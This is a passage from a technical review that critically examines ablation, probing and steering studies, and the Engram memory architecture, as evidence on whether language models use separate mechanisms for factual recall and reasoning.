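Song and colleagues scored the same MMLU questions by likelihood and by generation. With likelihood scoring, only the first few layers mattered much. When the models had to generate their answers, removing middle or deep layers also caused large drops in their scores. The questions required the same knowledge each time, so the scoring method alone can make it look as if reasoning needs deeper layers. Because the researchers scored their main knowledge and retrieval tests by likelihood and GSM8K by generation, their comparison cannot show whether deeper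 layers matter more on GSM8K because it requires reasoning or because of how it was scored.

Errors can build up over the tokens of a long answer, as they can over the steps of an inference. If each token had a 1% risk of a fatal error, a 200-token solution would avoid one 13% of the time (0.99²⁰⁰), though real models can recover from some errors. Removing a layer lowered Llama's accuracy by at most 6 points on MathQA and by about ten times as much on GSM8K, though both test mathematics. Part of that gap may be because Llama had less accuracy to lose on MathQA.

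Generation is arguably the better test of reasoning, since models now do most of their reasoning in writing, but researchers who use it should test recall by generation too. In *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) tested both this way with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They set all the weights of one layer to zero and had the model write answers to GSM8K, MATH and TriviaQA questions.

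Removing layer 23 in Qwen, or layer 15 or 18 in Llama, lowered mathematics accuracy by 60–80%. Apart from the first layers, which the models needed to produce coherent text, no layer was as important for TriviaQA, where the largest drops were 10–30%. The critical layers for mathematics stayed the same after instruction training, reinforcement learning and distillation (training on a stronger model's outputs). Layer 23 is late in Qwen, which has 28 layers, but layers 15 and 18 are near the middle of Llama.

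Answer length could still explain part of the contrast. The trivia prompt for most Qwen models asked for a direct and concise answer, while the mathematics prompts asked for steps. Some of the other models were told to think step by step on trivia too, and they also showed no critical layer there, which is evidence that length is not the whole explanation. But Nepal and colleagues accepted a trivia response if the right answer appeared anywhere in it, so a longer response had more chances to be marked correct. In mathematics, writing more steps gave a model more chances to make a mistake.

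Two sample solutions suggest what the critical layers contribute. In the problem, Joy reads 8 pages in 20 minutes, and the model must work out how many hours she needs to read 120. Without layer 23, Qwen correctly found that she reads 0.4 pages a minute, then gave 120/0.4 as 2,400 instead of 300. Without layer 15, Llama gave 20/8 as 4 and later 480/60 as 96. Both models planned sensible steps but failed at division. Removing these layers, like deleting weights in the work by Merullo and colleagues, may have impaired calculation more than reasoning.

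Results from removing single attention heads are also hard to interpret. Song and colleagues found that removing any one of a few heads in the last layer of Qwen3-8B lowered GSM8K accuracy by about 60 points. In a distilled version of Llama, removing a single head never lowered accuracy by more than about 3 points. They call the important heads reasoning heads. But a head in the last layer cannot pass an intermediate result to a later layer in the same forward pass, so it may instead be needed for writing any long answer. Testing the same heads on a long writing task that requires no reasoning would help distinguish these explanations.

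### A double dissociation in Qwen2.5-7B

All these experiments look for the layers that matter most to one ability. Fartale and colleagues instead reported selective damage to each ability, with each ablation lowering one by 14–15% and the other by only 2–3%. Their study used few prompts, some of which required only easy reasoning, and there are also problems with their choice of which parts to ablate.

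The researchers chose the parts by comparing the model's activity at the last token of recall prompts and reasoning prompts. The prompts differ in length, although the researchers describe them as equal in length and difficulty. "What is the capital of France?" has six words, and the matching reasoning question, about which continent Paris is in, has 17. The linguistics puzzles are even longer. A part that was more active on reasoning prompts might therefore respond to long prompts, or to prompts that contain several statements.

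The layers they identified also contradict the order they describe. According to the text, layers 0 to 6 mainly serve recall, layers 7 to 16 are mixed, and layers 17 to 27 serve reasoning. The table of layers whose preference was stable lists something else:

| Preference | Layers |
|---|---|
| Recall | 3–6, 8–15, 17, 19, 25 |
| Reasoning | 1, 2, 18 |

Two of the three reasoning layers come before every recall layer, and one of the recall layers is almost at the end of the model.

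Fartale and colleagues also do not specify how many heads and neurons they disabled in each layer. When they disabled the reasoning parts, including those in layer 1, recall fell by only 3%. Nepal and colleagues found that Qwen models stopped producing coherent text when they lost layer 1, so Fartale and colleagues must have disabled only part of it.

The small effects are hard to interpret as well, since 2% or 3% of 30 prompts is less than one prompt. The figures may be averages over several ablations. The researchers used cross-validation to check that their choice of parts was stable, but they don't mention measuring the damage on new prompts. Their result is weak evidence for separate mechanisms and a reason to run a larger experiment.

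### Ten abilities and ten benchmarks

In *Benchmark Profiling*, Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025) made the most direct attempt to link benchmarks to models' internal parts. They defined ten abilities, including long-term knowledge recall, deductive reasoning and quantitative reasoning, and used a language model to write 2,000 multiple-choice questions for each. Ten volunteers then matched a sample of the questions to the abilities and chose the intended ability 92% of the time.

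For each ability, the researchers calculated how much every weight θ mattered to the model's loss L on the matching questions:

importance of θ = |∂L/∂θ × θ|

The product approximates how much the loss would change if the weight became zero. They set the most important 1.024% of the MLP weights to zero, tested the damaged model on ten established benchmarks, and calculated an Ability Impact Score:

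impact = (original accuracy − damaged accuracy) / (original accuracy − accuracy from guessing)

For example, if a model falls from 80% to 69% on a four-option test, the impact is 11/55, or 0.2. The table gives scores for Llama 3.1 8B on an open-ended trivia test (NQ-Open, a version of Natural Questions), GSM8K and two logic tests.

| Ability removed | NQ-Open | GSM8K | Logical deduction | LogiQA |
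|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term knowledge | 0.086 | 0.091 | 0.047 | −0.010 |
| Quantitative reasoning | 0.070 | 0.060 | 0.069 | −0.003 |
| Deductive reasoning | 0.059 | 0.075 | 0.068 | 0.019 |
| Spatial reasoning | 0.094 | 0.060 | 0.034 | 0.006 |

Removing the "knowledge" weights lowered scores on NQ-Open, a trivia test, and GSM8K, a math test, about equally. If knowledge and reasoning relied on separate mechanisms, NQ-Open scores should have fallen more. GSM8K scores fell more when the "knowledge" weights were removed than when the "quantitative" ones were, and NQ-Open scores fell most when the "spatial" weights were removed. The two logic tests came closer to the expected pattern, since removing the "deductive" weights lowered their scores more than removing the "knowledge" weights did, but the differences were small.

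Kim and colleagues conclude that most benchmarks draw on several abilities. That may well be true, but they didn't compare their results with a random ablation. If zeroing any 1% of the MLP weights lowers performance by a few points, many of these scores could reflect general damage. The largest scores, up to 0.33, are for the programming test HumanEval, where a single wrong token can break the program the model writes.

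Some of the published numbers are also inconsistent. In a separate comparison in the same paper, removing the quantitative weights lowered accuracy from 77.3% to 74.2% on GSM8K and from 17.9% to 13.6% on NQ-Open. By the formula, these drops give impacts of 0.04 and 0.24, not the published 0.060 and 0.070. Removing the quantitative weights would then have about six times as much impact on trivia as on school mathematics.

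The researchers also report that the profiles of Llama, Qwen and Mistral models broadly agree, with an average similarity of 0.64, where 1 means identical. But by their formula, two profiles of ten values picked uniformly at random between 0 and 1 would score well over 0.8, so 0.64 is no evidence that removing the same ability has the same effects in different models.

### Weights specific to mathematics

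Christ, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Math Neurosurgery*, did include a random baseline. They wanted to find weights that a model needs for mathematics but not for other tasks. For each weight w, they calculated

score = |w| × ‖x‖

where ‖x‖ is the overall size of the inputs that reach the weight. A small weight with large inputs can thus rank above a large weight with small ones. They added up the scores over sample questions, once for mathematics and once for either reading comprehension (a test called RACE) or MMLU. They then took the weights that ranked highest for mathematics and excluded those that also ranked highest for the other task.

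In Llama 3.2 1B, excluding the weights that also matter for other tasks left 1.5–1.8% of the model's weights. Setting these to zero removed nearly all of the model's ability to solve GSM8K problems, while scores on RACE and MMLU fell about as much as when the researchers deleted the same number of weights at random. Deleting the top mathematics weights without the exclusion step destroyed performance on everything, so the weights that matter most for mathematics largely matter for other tasks too. Four other models with up to 8 billion parameters showed similar patterns.

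The effect carried over to tasks not used to find the weights. Scores on three other mathematics tests collapsed, while scores on five tests of language and common sense mostly held up. One of the mathematics tests, MathQA, is multiple choice in its standard form. This makes it less likely that the weights matter only for long answers, though models this small may have had little accuracy to lose on MathQA.

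Enlarging the selected weights by 1–10% improved GSM8K scores by 4–17%, but enlarging random weights also helped in some models. Even if enlarging random weights had never helped, the improvement would not show where the model normally does mathematics, as with editing facts.

Christ and colleagues found these mathematics weights spread fairly evenly over the layers, whereas Nepal and colleagues found a few critical layers. Both can be true, because many layers may contribute to a calculation that still has to pass through one of them. But that spread does not fit a simple division between knowledge in early layers and reasoning in late ones.

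The damage may be less specific to mathematics than it appears. After the deletion, the model's answer to a sample GSM8K problem became incoherent, while its answers to reading and knowledge questions remained readable. The researchers tried eight deletion sizes and reported the one that worked best. Most importantly, they showed only a single dissociation, because they did not look for weights whose deletion harms factual recall but spares mathematics. Their other tasks also included little formal reasoning without numbers.

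### Different neurons in the same layers

Studying individual neurons allows finer distinctions than studying whole layers. Han and colleagues compared language with formal, social and physical reasoning, and found that the important neurons for all four were mostly in the same middle-to-late layers but were largely different neurons. Only the language neurons also had a substantial presence in early layers. Removing a middle-to-late layer would therefore damage several abilities at once, without revealing that they depend on largely different neurons.

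An ablation's selectivity depends on its size. In Qwen2.5-32B, ablating the top 0.05% of neurons for a task lowered accuracy on other tasks in the same domain about 13 times as much as on tasks in other domains. With the top 5%, the ratio was 2.6. Ablating too many neurons can therefore hide a separation between mechanisms, which may be another reason some broad ablations damage everything.

How neurons are disabled also matters. The main experiment replaced each neuron's activation with its value on a contrasting prompt, which pushes the model towards a wrong answer. For neurons important to formal reasoning, the researchers compared this method with two others.

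| Replacement value | Drop on other formal tasks | Drop on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Value on a contrasting prompt | 32.9 points | 2.7 points |
| Average value | 8.0 points | 0.6 points |
| Zero | 6.2 points | 0.7 points |

When the replacement only removes information, the loss is still selective but much smaller. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) warn particularly against setting activations to zero. Activations are seldom zero in normal use, so this can harm a model by putting it in a state it has never been in.

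Several of the 46 tasks in Han and colleagues' experiment are arithmetic tasks that differ only in whether the problem is written in digits or words, so some of the carry-over within formal reasoning is between nearly identical tasks. The physical tasks consist of questions such as whether a hollow rubber duck floats, which a model could answer largely from stored knowledge. The separation between formal and physical reasoning may therefore partly be one between reasoning and knowledge, though Han and colleagues did not design the tasks to test this.

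Hanna and colleagues show that tasks can use different neurons without relying on different abilities. For ten tasks in five models, they looked for the circuit, the smallest set of connected parts that can do the task when everything else is disabled. Circuits for grammar and similar tasks overlapped little with circuits for tasks that use language to reason or recall facts, but the circuits within the grammar group also overlapped little with one another. The two groups differed more clearly when the researchers tested each circuit on other tasks, because circuits did better on tasks from their own group than on tasks from the other. A study of recall and reasoning should compare two recall tasks with each other before it treats low overlap between recall and reasoning as evidence of separate mechanisms.

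### Controls for a double dissociation

A convincing test would start with recall and reasoning questions of similar difficulty. Even if the undamaged model answers both kinds equally well, its accuracy on one kind may fall faster when any part is disabled. Researchers can check for this by disabling random parts and seeing whether both scores fall at about the same rate.

Both tests should also use the same scoring and answer format, for example a choice of four options. Elhelo and colleagues' results are a reason to repeat the comparison in a second format, such as short written answers.

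Ablation studies need several random ablations as controls. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compares the effects of removing heads sensitive to a problem's content, heads sensitive to its abstract structure, and an equal number of random heads from outside both sets. It does this for every number of heads up to half the model's total, with five random selections each time. Heads that are assigned different roles may not have separate functions. In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, removing heads with different supposed roles in a logical inference had different effects in Qwen3. In Llama 3.1, however, the damage levelled off after only eight heads were removed, and the roles were not cleanly separated.

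Removing an equal number of random parts may still be too weak a control, because most parts of a large model matter little. A stricter control would be an ablation that raises the model's perplexity on ordinary text by the same amount. Another strict control is to remove parts that are important for the other ability, as Han and colleagues did with their domains.

Finally, measuring the damage on new tasks helps rule out neurons that respond only to the wording of one test. The table compares the four studies that select model parts for particular abilities and test the effects on other abilities.

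| Study | Plain recall tested | Similar difficulty | Same answer format | Comparison of equal size | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fartale and colleagues | Yes | Not shown | No | Random parts | None described |
| Kim and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Weights for other abilities | Yes |
| Christ and colleagues | No | No | Partly | Random weights | Yes |
| Han and colleagues | No | Yes | Mostly | Neurons for other domains | Yes |

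Researchers could test the missing case with Han and colleagues' method by adding a domain of factual recall. "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Japan is" form a suitable pair of prompts because changing one word changes the answer. Pairs about authors, languages and chemical elements would show whether the same neurons are used to recall different kinds of fact. For reasoning, the prompts could state invented rules, as in the question about Rex the dop, and require an equally short answer. If the mechanisms are separate, ablating the neurons for capitals should harm recall of authors but not reasoning with invented rules, and ablating the neurons for one set of rules should harm reasoning with other rules but not recall of capitals.

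## Reading the distinction from a model's activations

Researchers can also read a model's activations without removing any of its parts. If recall and reasoning depend on separate parts, the residual stream might show whether the model is about to recall or reason. Most experiments of this kind use activations from the last token of the prompt, when the model has read the whole question but has not written anything.

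### A direction that points towards reasoning

The strongest positive result comes from Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They gave two sets of questions to models with 7 to 9 billion parameters from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and OLMo families. The reasoning set R contained GSM8K, its translation into ten languages (MGSM) and part of MMLU-Pro. The memory set M contained the trivia test PopQA, the humanities questions from a Chinese exam called C-Eval, and the rest of MMLU-Pro. For each layer, they took the residual stream h(x) at the last token of every question x and calculated

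r = average of h(x) over R − average of h(x) over M

The vector r points from the average memory question to the average reasoning question. If the stream had only two numbers, and the averages were (3, 1) for reasoning and (1, 2) for memory, r would be (2, −1). The position of any question along this direction is

position = h(x) · r / ‖r‖

In the middle layers, reasoning questions mostly had positive positions and memory questions negative ones, in both English and Chinese and with or without answer options. Programming problems, which need both abilities, fell near the boundary. In three of the four model families, the pattern was much the same before and after instruction training, which suggests that it forms in pretraining.

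The position also reflected how much reasoning a question needs. Hong and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o rate each MMLU-Pro question from 0 (pure recall) to 1 (several steps of reasoning). The rank correlation between rating and position was 0.84 in Llama 3 8B and 0.75 in Mistral 7B.

These correlations are partly circular, because the researchers used the same ratings to sort the MMLU-Pro questions into R and M. The ratings also depend heavily on arithmetic. The researchers told GPT-4o to add 0.5 if a question contained numbers and 0.3 for each step of calculation, and to give 0 for "the inference of humanities knowledge". Their instructions included a sample question about whether an injured neighbour can recover damages, which they scored 0.35, low enough for the memory set, even though they described it as requiring multi-step reasoning. Since the rest of the reasoning set came from GSM8K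 and MGSM, the direction may largely separate questions about quantities from all other questions.

### Steering along the direction

To test whether a model uses r, Hong and colleagues changed the residual stream in one layer while the model worked on a question:

h′ = h + αr

A positive α pushes the stream towards the average reasoning question, and a negative α towards the average memory question. The table gives the resulting accuracy gains in percentage points.

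| Model | MMLU-Pro, memory | PopQA | C-Eval, humanities | MMLU-Pro, reasoning | GSM8K | MGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 7.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 9.3 | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 12.6 | 1.1 | 0 | 15.5 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 5.8 | 0.8 | 5.8 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 5.6 | 0.9 | 2.9 | 5.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

The researchers chose the sign of α from the known question type, negative for the three memory tests and positive for the three reasoning tests, and chose its size by trying several values on separate validation questions. The gains show that someone who already knows the question type can use α to help the model, but not that the model itself switches between recall and reasoning along this direction. Gemma gained nothing on C-Eval, and Mistral gained nothing on MGSM. Outside MMLU-Pro, nine of the 16 changes were 1.2 points or less.

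Some of the gains may come from steering the model to finish more of its answers or to write them in a form that is easier to grade. Hong and colleagues limited answers to 200 tokens, which may have cut many of them short or made them hard to grade. Without steering, they measured only 11.5% on GSM8K for OLMo 2 7B, while Merullo and colleagues measured 67.5%.

Their better evidence comes from varying α on the same questions. Raising α improved accuracy in all four models on GSM8K and on GSM-Symbolic, a set of 5,000 problems made by changing the numbers and other details in 100 GSM8K problems. Lowering it improved accuracy on the memory questions from MMLU-Pro. A random disturbance is unlikely to have opposite effects on the two kinds of question, so the direction seems to affect how the models answer.

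A single direction produces both effects, so although they look a little like a double dissociation, they could reflect a trade-off between two styles of answering rather than two separate mechanisms. If r mainly represents quantities, pushing a model's activations along it may make the model more inclined to calculate, which would help with word problems but harm answers about history.

Hong and colleagues also examined 184 questions that Llama had answered wrongly and whose position disagreed with GPT-4o's rating. Steering towards the side that matched the rating corrected 21% of the answers. But accuracy on these questions could not fall, since all the original answers were wrong, and with ten answer options, switching to another option at random would correct about 11%. The researchers do not report a comparison with random directions.

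### Decoding a label and sharing a computation

A label is decodable if some rule can recover it from a model's activations. Separate mechanisms for knowledge and reasoning would also require a computation that recall tasks share and reasoning tasks don't use. A model could have a different mechanism for each of 16 exam subjects and no general mechanism for recall or reasoning. Its activations would still reveal the subject of a question, so a probe could learn to label eight subjects "knowledge" and eight "reasoning" by memorizing which subjects belong to each group.

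A linear probe can split the average activations for 16 subjects into any two groups of eight, even the first and last eight in alphabetical order. In a space with at least n − 1 dimensions, a flat boundary can divide n points into any two groups, unless the points happen to line up in some special way. An activation vector has thousands of dimensions, far more than the 15 needed for 16 subjects.

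Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, give an example that compares three kinds of reasoning, rather than knowledge and reasoning. They took deductive questions from LogiQA 2.0, inductive ones from the science test ARC-Challenge, and abductive ones, which ask for the best explanation of two observations, from αNLI. A probe on layer 32 of Qwen3-14B identified the kind of reasoning with 100% accuracy. But each kind came from a single dataset, so the probe could have distinguished the datasets by vocabulary, topic or the number of answer options, which was two in αNLI and four in the others.

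The researchers then subtracted from the activations everything that a linear model could predict from the source dataset, the number of options and the length of the response. The probe's accuracy fell to about 33.5%, which is chance level. Sahoo and colleagues conclude that format explains the whole separation. That conclusion is too strong, because subtracting what the dataset predicts makes the three datasets' average activations nearly equal. This would also remove any real difference between kinds of reasoning, a problem they list among the study's limitations.

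They also tried steering the model on up to 15 questions it had answered wrongly. Pushing the activations towards another kind of reasoning corrected 40.0% of the answers. Random directions of the same strength corrected 31.7% on average, and five of the 20 random directions did at least as well as the chosen one (p = 0.286). The test is too small to rule out a real effect. Still, if random pushes can correct nearly a third of a model's errors, the 21% that Hong and colleagues report is hard to interpret without the same control.

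### Does the direction survive training?

If r were a fixed part of a model's internal mechanisms, it should remain after further training. DiRL, a reinforcement learning method, makes a similar assumption, because it calculates a reasoning direction before training and uses it as a guide throughout. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) tested the assumption on Qwen3-0.6B, a small model with 28 layers, using 200 mathematics problems and 200 trivia questions of similar length.

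Before reinforcement learning, the difference between the two averages alone sorted 99.75% of held-out questions correctly. A probe using all 1,024 dimensions did no better. However, a classifier based only on which words a question contained reached 96%, so the activations may mostly reflect the vocabulary of mathematics and trivia.

Nabi then repeated the measurement on a public version of the model that had been trained with reinforcement learning on GSM8K. The two groups were still almost perfectly separable, but along a different direction. The cosine between the old and new directions, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular, averaged 0.45 over the layers and fell to 0.17 in the middle of the network. Two random directions in 1,024 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero, so the old and new directions are related but far from identical.

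Some of the change may not be due to training. Even in the original model, the direction from the averages and the one from a trained probe had a mean cosine of only 0.85, because many directions can separate two groups this far apart. The rest of the residual stream also changed. In the last layer, activations for the same question before and after training had an average cosine of 0.49.

Nabi distinguishes between whether a label stays decodable, whether its direction stays the same and whether the mechanism stays the same, but tests only the first two. The model could carry out the same computation after its activations have rotated, so a change in direction would not show that the mechanism had changed. The evidence comes from one small model and a later version of it that someone else trained. Researchers comparing "the reasoning direction" across models should at least find it again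 in each one.

### Eight subjects against eight

*Do Knowledge- and Reasoning-Oriented Benchmarks Induce Stable Representation Signatures in LLMs?* (Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad, 2026) is the most careful test of a shared signature. It covered five recent models with 7 to 31 billion parameters and used 100 questions from each of 16 MMLU subjects, all with the same prompt and four answer options. The eight knowledge subjects included anatomy, world history, medical genetics and professional law. The eight reasoning subjects included formal logic, college mathematics, conceptual physics and high-school statistics.

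At the last token of each prompt, the researchers recorded the output of every attention step (or the similar step that some models use instead), the output of every MLP layer, and the residual stream after each layer. After discarding minor dimensions, they measured how far apart the two groups were at each of these sites:

ratio = ‖average for knowledge − average for reasoning‖² / (variance within knowledge + variance within reasoning)

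They trained a probe at the site with the highest ratio. They tested it only on subjects absent from its training data, so that it could not score well by memorizing two lists of subjects. For example, a probe tested on anatomy questions was trained without any.

Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad also tested the procedure on meaningless labels. There are 12,870 ways to label eight of the 16 subjects "knowledge" and the other eight "reasoning". For each, they chose the best site again, retrained the probe and recorded its score. The p-value is the share of all labellings that score at least as high as the real one, and they set its threshold at 0.01 in advance.

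A control experiment shows why these precautions matter. The researchers split the subjects into two groups alphabetically and trained a probe on OLMo 3 7B to tell the groups apart. They scored it with macro-F1, a measure of accuracy averaged over the two groups, on which guessing scores about 0.5. When questions from every subject appeared in both the training and test data, the probe scored 0.80, and a conventional significance test gave p = 0.0001. When they held out whole subjects, the score fell to 0.57 (p = 0.23). The first probe had learned to recognize individual subjects, so it could score well even if the model did not represent the alphabetical split.

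With the real labels, the probes did much better than this control, and all five passed the threshold (p ≤ 0.0042). The probes can therefore decode the label even for subjects left out of their training. This could still be because the subjects within each group use similar language, especially since some, such as college and high-school mathematics, are closely related. To test this, the researchers trained a matching classifier on short sequences of letters from the prompts, and it scored 0.755 without using a model's activations.

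| Model | Score of probe on activations | Advantage over prompt text | p-value of advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.781 | 0.048 | 0.29 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 0.804 | 0.070 | 0.18 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.805 | 0.047 | 0.29 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.796 | 0.017 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.805 | 0.051 | 0.30 |

The advantage is the difference in score between two 64-feature probes, so it does not equal the first score minus 0.755. It is positive for all five models but significant for none. Because all five models were given the same questions, their small positive differences are weaker evidence than the same results from five independent experiments would be.

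In another analysis, the researchers subtracted from the activations whatever a linear model could predict from the prompt's letters. The scores fell to between 0.61 and 0.70. None of the five p-values met the threshold of 0.01, though four were below 0.05 before correction for testing several models. As with the subtraction by Sahoo and colleagues, this could have removed some real signal along with the wording.

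If knowledge and reasoning had a common signature, the best site to read it should also stay roughly the same when the tests change. The researchers repeated the search with ten subjects from MMLU-Pro, and again with a mixed set in which they compared knowledge tests such as TriviaQA with reasoning tests such as GSM8K. The table gives the best site for each set, with layers numbered from 0.

| Model | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | Mixed benchmarks |
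|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | Layer 3, MLP | Layer 3, MLP | Layer 5, attention |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | Layer 0, MLP | Layer 0, MLP | Layer 8, attention |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | Layer 2, MLP | Layer 1, attention | Layer 11, attention |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | Layer 1, attention | Layer 11, MLP | Layer 5, MLP |
| Gemma 4 31B | Layer 23, MLP | Layer 12, attention | Layer 14, MLP |

No model had the same selected site across all three sets. Even on the MMLU questions alone, changing the formula for measuring separation always changed the selected site. This matters for ablation studies such as the one by Fartale and colleagues, who might have disabled different parts if they had used another set of prompts.

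The researchers also followed two models through training. In OLMo 3 7B, accuracy rose from 28% to 59% on knowledge subjects and from 28% to 46% on reasoning subjects. Meanwhile, the separation between the two groups of subjects in the residual stream, averaged over the layers, fell from 0.275 to 0.156. In Apertus 1.0 8B, accuracy rose by similar amounts, but the separation grew from 0.252 to 0.323. The separation therefore did not change consistently as scores improved, though two training runs are too few to establish a general rule.

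### How large an effect the test could miss

Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad warn that their test could miss moderate effects. To measure its sensitivity, they added an artificial difference between two arbitrary groups of subjects to OLMo's activations and checked whether the probe could detect it after the adjustment for wording. The test detected a difference of two standard deviations along one direction in none of ten attempts. It detected a difference of four standard deviations in five of ten. When the procedure also had to choose the site and outperform the prompt text, it failed all ten times even at four standard deviations.

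These differences are substantial. If the activations follow a bell curve, someone who knew the direction could sort about 84% of questions correctly at a difference of two standard deviations and 98% at four. The comparison with prompt text could also miss a real advantage. With meaningless labels, activations beat text by more than 0.11 to 0.13, depending on the model, in about one case in 20, so a real advantage of 0.10 would not have been significant.

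The insensitivity comes mainly from having only 16 subjects. More questions from the same subjects would not add independent examples of "knowledge" or "reasoning". Hong and colleagues used thousands of questions, but these came from only five sources (counting GSM8K and its translation as two), and one of them, MMLU-Pro, supplied both knowledge and reasoning questions. A convincing study would need many more unrelated tasks of each kind, preferably with similar vocabulary.

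### Answers that are readable before the model writes

Wang and colleagues classed eight of their 24 benchmarks as mainly testing knowledge and the other 16 as mainly testing reasoning. For each benchmark, they measured sparsity, the share of values in Qwen2.5-7B's residual stream that were close to zero at the last token of the question. Sparsity differed most clearly between benchmarks in the early layers, but the differences did not match the split between knowledge and reasoning. LogiQA (reasoning) and TruthfulQA (knowledge) had high sparsity, while CommonsenseQA (reasoning) and SciQ (knowledge) had low sparsity.

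Much of the variation between benchmarks came from how the prompts ended. When the researchers added "Answer:" to every question, so that all prompts ended with the same token, the benchmarks became more alike and their order changed considerably. Early-layer sparsity did not differ significantly between the two classes before this change (p = 0.19) or after it (p = 0.21).

A different measure did distinguish the benchmarks. Wang and colleagues used probes to identify the correct answer option, rather than a label such as "reasoning", on two knowledge and two reasoning benchmarks. The table compares the best probe for Qwen2.5-7B with always guessing the most common option.

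| Benchmark | Class | Gain over guessing |
|---|---|---|
| SciQ | Knowledge | 69 points |
| BioMixQA | Knowledge | 22 points |
| LogiQA | Reasoning | 18 points |
| MathQA | Reasoning | 11 points |

In Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B, the probes hardly beat guessing on LogiQA and MathQA but did better on the two knowledge benchmarks. The knowledge and reasoning benchmarks had originally used different prompt templates, so the researchers ran every benchmark with both templates. On average across the three models, the answers to knowledge questions were still easier to read from the activations.

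The contrast in Qwen depends heavily on SciQ, since BioMixQA is only four points ahead of LogiQA. There are also only six ways to label two of the four benchmarks as knowledge and the other two as reasoning, so even a perfect split could not give a p-value below 1/6 in the kind of test that Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad used.

The most likely explanation is that the model often hasn't worked out the answer to a reasoning question at the point where the probe is applied. Qwen2.5-7B scored 39% on MathQA with standard prompting and 83% when the researchers asked it to reason step by step. Its score on SciQ was about 95% either way. A probe applied at the end of the question can detect an answer that the model recalls immediately, but not one that it will work out over the next hundred tokens. This difference in timing could arise even if the same parts of the model handled both recall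 and reasoning.

It also means reading the last token of a question can miss a mechanism that operates only during written reasoning. Wang and colleagues followed Qwen's activity while it wrote answers to SciQ, MathQA and LogiQA. The spread of attention over the text fluctuated more during wrong answers than right ones on all three benchmarks, so this signal tracked errors on both knowledge and reasoning tasks. Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad ran a small pilot on OLMo with four subjects in each group. At one site in the last layer, the separation between knowledge and reasoning rose from 0.19 at the end of the prompt to 0.48 during the response, while the average over all layers fell. But the model gave its answer before explaining it, so the pilot did not cover written reasoning that leads to an answer.

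## Models built with a separate memory

Researchers who ablate or probe an ordinary model have to guess where its knowledge is. Developers can avoid this by building a store for facts into the model before training. If knowledge and reasoning are independent, a better store should raise knowledge scores and leave reasoning scores unchanged. Engram, which researchers at Peking University and the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in January 2026, allows a direct test of this prediction.

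### How Engram works

An ordinary transformer rebuilds a familiar name from its tokens every time it reads one. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an example in which a model reads "Diana, Princess of Wales". The early layers represent "Wales" as a country, the next ones represent a royal title, and layer 6 is the first to represent Diana. The paper's Engram module replaces some of this work with a lookup.

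At each token position, Engram takes the last two tokens and the last three as two short phrases. A hash function, a fixed rule that turns any input into a number, converts each phrase into a row number in a large table of vectors. There are too many possible phrases for each to have its own row, so unrelated phrases sometimes share one. Engram uses eight hash functions for each phrase length because two phrases are unlikely to share a row under all eight. It joins the 16 retrieved vectors into one long vector, e.

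The same phrase always retrieves the same vector, even where its usual meaning doesn't fit. A gate therefore compares e with the residual stream h:

gate = σ(h · k / √d), with k = W₁e

output = gate × W₂e

W₁ and W₂ are learned matrices, d is the number of values in h, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The model first rescales h and k to a standard length. With d = 2,560, as in the main experiments, a cosine of 0.05 between h and k gives a gate of about 0.93, and a cosine of −0.05 gives about 0.07 (ignoring learned scaling). After a small step that mixes in nearby positions, the model adds the output to the residual stream. Training adjusts the table and the rest of the model (the backbone) together.

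In the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", the lookup at "Tower" can add information about the tower, much like the enrichment step that Geva and colleagues found in ordinary models. Attention heads presumably still have to extract the city. Engram therefore moves only part of the recall process into a table.

Cheng and colleagues also tried different splits of a mixture-of-experts model's idle parameters (those it doesn't use for a given token) between experts and memory, keeping the model's total size and computation per token fixed. In a model with 9.9 billion parameters, the loss fell from 1.7248 with experts alone to 1.7109 when memory took about a fifth of the idle parameters. With about 60% in memory, the model did no better than with experts alone, so a memory table can evidently replace some experts but not most of them.

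### Gains on knowledge and reasoning

The main comparison is between two models, each with 26.7 billion parameters, of which 3.8 billion are active for each token. Both were trained on the same 262 billion tokens. One has 72 experts to choose from in each layer. The other, Engram-27B, has 55 experts in each layer and a memory of 5.7 billion parameters. A third model, Engram-40B, also has 55 experts, but its memory has 18.5 billion parameters.

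| Benchmark | Experts only | Engram-27B | Engram-40B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (recall) | 48.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
| PopQA (recall) | 19.2 | 19.4 | 21.2 |
| MMLU (mixed) | 57.4 | 60.4 | 60.6 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 58.4 | 60.6 | 62.6 |
| MATH (mathematics) | 28.3 | 30.7 | 30.6 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 37.8 | 40.8 | 38.4 |

Engram-27B beat the model without memory on all 27 benchmarks that Cheng and colleagues report. Some of the gains are small enough to be noise, such as the 3 points on HumanEval, which amount to about five of its 164 problems. But the prediction that only knowledge scores would rise clearly fails, since the reasoning benchmark BBH gained 5.0 points, while the knowledge benchmarks TriviaQA and PopQA gained 1.9 and 0.2.

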